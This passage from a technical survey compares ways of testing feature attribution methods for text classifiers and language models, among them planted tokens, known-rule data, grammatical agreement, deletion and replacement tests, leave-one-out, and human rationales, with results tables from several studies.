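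The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first (for single tokens) or in the top two (for the other rules). Each range covers the three datasets. The gradient method scores each token by the L2 norm of its gradient. Integrated Gradients uses the mask token as its baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
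|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The gradient was the best method for BERT but found only about half of the planted pairs in the LSTM. Gradient × input was perfect for single tokens in the LSTM but poor for BERT. So a method that passes this test on one model may fail on another.

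Planted rules are also simpler than most natural evidence. A review can be negative because of sarcasm, or because faint praise builds up over several paragraphs, and then no short list of tokens is the right answer. Going from one token to two lowered the score of gradient × input on the LSTM from 1.00 to as little as 0.35, so success with a simple rule is weak evidence about complicated ones. Bastings and colleagues reply that real classifiers learn simple shortcuts. For example, some largely ignore a film review's text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". For a developer looking for such shortcuts, the test is close to the real task. But it only checks whether the right tokens rank highest, so it can't show whether the sizes or signs of the scores are correct.

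Planting also works for methods that score training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes language models on invented facts, so each fact can only come from the documents that define it. Comparing standard methods with these known answers showed that averaging over a whole document dilutes the evidence, which is usually in a few tokens. The usual training error makes this worse, because its slope with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. A token predicted with 99% probability has a slope of only −0.01. Replacing the error with the token's negative log-odds gives a slope of −1 at any probability, which makes the important tokens stand out.

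### Data from a known rule

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright generated tabular data from rules of the form

y = β₁g(x₁) + β₂g(x₂) + … + βₚg(xₚ) + noise

They trained networks on the data and, for each feature, correlated the attribution scores with the true effects, βⱼg(xⱼ), across 1,000 test cases. Integrated Gradients with the average input as baseline did well, as did methods based on Shapley values. The plain gradient's correlations varied widely around zero for continuous features and were often negative for binary ones. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but much worse on curved ones.

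In another test, only ten of 20 features affected the outcome, and each method had to rank those ten highest. The plain gradient was now almost perfect for linear effects. To see how it can fail one test and pass the other, suppose y = x₁ and x₂ has no effect. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in every case, so it always identifies the right feature. But it stays at 1 as the contribution of x₁ changes, so it doesn't measure the size of that contribution. Gradient × input tracks the contribution, but when x₁ is 0 it gives both features a score of 0, which doesn't distinguish them.

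A known rule describes the data rather than the network that attribution scores are meant to explain. If noise prevents the network from learning a feature's weak effect, a faithful method should give that feature a score near zero, but the test will count this as an error. The rules in Koenen and Wright's study were additive, with no interactions, and the features were uncorrelated. For an additive function, Integrated Gradients gives each feature its true effect minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the method is bound to succeed if the network has learned the rule. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. Their data can't support that conclusion for language models, where interactions between words are another major cause.

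### Sentences where grammar determines the answer

English verbs agree with their subjects, so grammar determines the right verb form in "The keys to the cabinet are". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this agreement to test attribution methods on about 29,000 natural sentences. The attribution target was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the form with the opposite grammatical number. Parsing software identified each subject, and the researchers scored only sentences where the model preferred the correct form.

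The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit divides the logit among the model's layers and traces the attention layers' shares back to tokens. The version of LRP in the table treats attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes part of the score back through them.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
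| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit was best for GPT-2 and AttnLRP for Llama, and the same was true of larger models from each family. Arras and colleagues could not explain why.

The test assumes that the model gets the verb's number from the subject, but the model doesn't have to do this. In "These keys to the old cabinet are", "These" is also plural and could lead a model to choose "are". Restricting the test to correct predictions doesn't rule this out, since either word leads to the right answer. The test would penalize a method that gave "These" the highest score, even if the method had described the model correctly. Changing "keys" to "key" and checking whether the model switches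 to "is" would show how much it relies on the subject. But "These key" is ungrammatical, and the model might respond to that instead.

The best methods are so far above chance that they have probably detected real use of the subject. Random scores are an easy standard, though, because a method that simply favoured nouns would also beat them. The expected answers can also contain mistakes. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. On that benchmark, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for GPT-2 Small, while Arras and colleagues measured 0.81. (This measure is 1 if the subject always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.)

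### Removing words and keeping words

Researchers can avoid assumptions about which words should matter by changing the text and measuring what the model does. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out comprehensiveness and sufficiency in their basic form, for a single set of tokens:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here f is the probability of the model's original answer, and r is the set of top-scoring tokens. Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.40 without two highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good results. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

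Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results. If either of two words is enough for the answer, keeping one of them preserves the output, so sufficiency is good. Removing only that word changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is zero. CPR, the measure used for heads and latents, works like sufficiency because it keeps the top-ranked features and replaces the rest.

No method of removing a word is neutral. Shilpika and colleagues delete tokens, *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces them with whitespace, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets their embeddings to zero. Each method produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines this problem. Normalised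 AOPC corrects for differences between models, and controlled retention corrects for the amount of text kept, but neither removes the problem.

### Random words and replacement words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare a method's top tokens with random sets of the same size. If strange text is what changes the output, random sets should change it about as much. The researchers keep the top 20% of tokens, delete or replace the others, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

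retention = [s(kept) − s(empty)] / [s(full) − s(empty)]

Here s is the model's score for its original answer. In the worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The two words beat 46 of 50 random pairs, a win rate of 92%. Replacing the deleted words with random words from other reviews lowers the score to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

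Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English classification tasks, a total of 56 combinations. With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of them, so the method's top tokens usually preserved the answer less well than random tokens did. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients. However, nine of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, and the margins of error reported for similar results are about five points, so only the other nine are clearly worse than random.

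In one of the clearest failures, the gradient for Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" in a sentence with "gorgeous, witty, seductive", and this selection did worse than every random set. This shows that the gradient is a bad guide to which words are enough for the answer. It may still have measured its own estimand correctly, since the output could have been most sensitive to tiny changes in the embedding of "a".

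The choice between deletion and replacement can change which attribution method scores higher. On a task where Llama 3.2 decides whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion, compared with about 84% for the gradient. With replacement, attention's win rate was 42.6% and the gradient's was about 83%.

Most gaps were much smaller. For attention on short texts, the median difference between deletion and replacement was 1.7 points. Switching between them moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. On full film reviews, replacement gave higher win rates for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves only fragments.

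Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both interventions and treating a large gap between their results as a sign of uncertainty. They regard agreement as strong evidence, but both interventions test whether the top tokens are enough by themselves, so a word that matters only together with a lower-ranked word can fail both.

Comparison with random sets improves on raw scores, though DeYoung and colleagues had already reported averages for random scores. On a fact-checking task, for example, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random scores had 0.034. Basu and Chakraborty also applied raw comprehensiveness and the win rate to the steps of models' written reasoning. The two measures led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only raw comprehensiveness was favourable. Removing almost any steps changed the answer, so a high score gave little evidence of which steps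 mattered.

### Should leave-one-out be the standard?

Some researchers use one attribution method as the standard for judging another. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats leave-one-out scores as ground truth and measures how closely LRP approximates them. It uses leave-one-out as the standard because those scores depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, while LRP also depends on how the network arranges its calculations.

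Their example is the product x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. AttnLRP's product rule splits the score equally between two factors. If the network calculates (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ gets 12 and x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If it calculates x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Both orders compute the same function, so the difference is a flaw in LRP. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. But these scores add up to 72, three times the output, so they can't be the right answer for a method meant to divide 24 among the inputs.

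You et al. then compared methods on a BERT classifier of film reviews. CP-LRP is the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants. The removal test measures how much less the output changes when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first than when the highest-scoring ones are, so higher values are better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, sentences | Removal test, sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, full reviews | Removal test, full reviews |
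|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

You et al. conclude from correlations with leave-one-out that passing scores back through the softmax, as AttnLRP does and CP-LRP doesn't, is a major source of error. On single sentences, CP-LRP's correlation is more than twice AttnLRP's. But AttnLRP did slightly better on the removal test for those sentences, so a step that lowers agreement with leave-one-out may not hurt results on the removal test.

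Leave-one-out itself did less than half as well as either version of LRP on the removal test for full reviews, probably because it gives low scores to words that can replace each other. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Long reviews are likely to have more such repetition.

Leave-one-out should be the standard for predicting what happens when one word is removed and the rest stay, but its scores depend on how the word is removed. You et al. hid each token from the attention layers and acknowledge that this may produce inputs unlike the training data.

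### What people highlight

Human rationales are the words or sentences that people mark as evidence for the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues collected them for seven datasets, including film reviews, questions about Wikipedia passages and reports of medical trials. On the six datasets where they measured agreement, annotators agreed substantially or better, with average Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This makes rationales a reasonable standard for plausibility. But annotators see only the text, so they can't know whether the model used the same evidence. Some of the original annotations also mark only enough evidence to justify the answer, so a method can score lower for finding other valid evidence.

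The results on medical trials show that a method can match expert judgment well without finding the tokens that most affect the model. Attention scored 0.51 at ranking the tokens experts had marked above the others, where 1 is perfect and random scores got 0.01. But removing the tokens with the most attention had no more effect on the model than removing random ones. The gradient matched the experts only slightly better than random scores did (0.02), but removing its top tokens had a larger, though still small, effect (0.046).

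For three models and two attribution methods, Basu and Chakraborty correlated each text's win rate with the overlap between the top tokens and human rationales. All six correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. Each used 351 to 493 texts, enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 about 80% of the time, so a weaker relationship remains possible. Noise may also have hidden a relationship, since each win rate comes from only 50 random sets. Even so, overlap with human rationales was not useful for predicting which attributions would pass the intervention test.

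### The best method for each test

Zhou and Shah point out that a test of attribution scores also defines the best possible scores. If the test deletes each word separately and correlates the effects with a method's scores, leave-one-out always gets a perfect 1, because its scores are those effects. For other tests, software can search for the best ranking. Zhou and Shah did this for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, using beam search with a RoBERTa classifier on sentences from film reviews.

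| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.006 |

They also note that, for any method, one can design a test on which it scores best, for example by measuring how close other methods' scores are to its own. A test therefore ranks methods only for the estimand and the kind of intervention it uses. LIME's advantage over leave-one-out in this table applies to deleting or keeping words in groups, not to deleting a single word.
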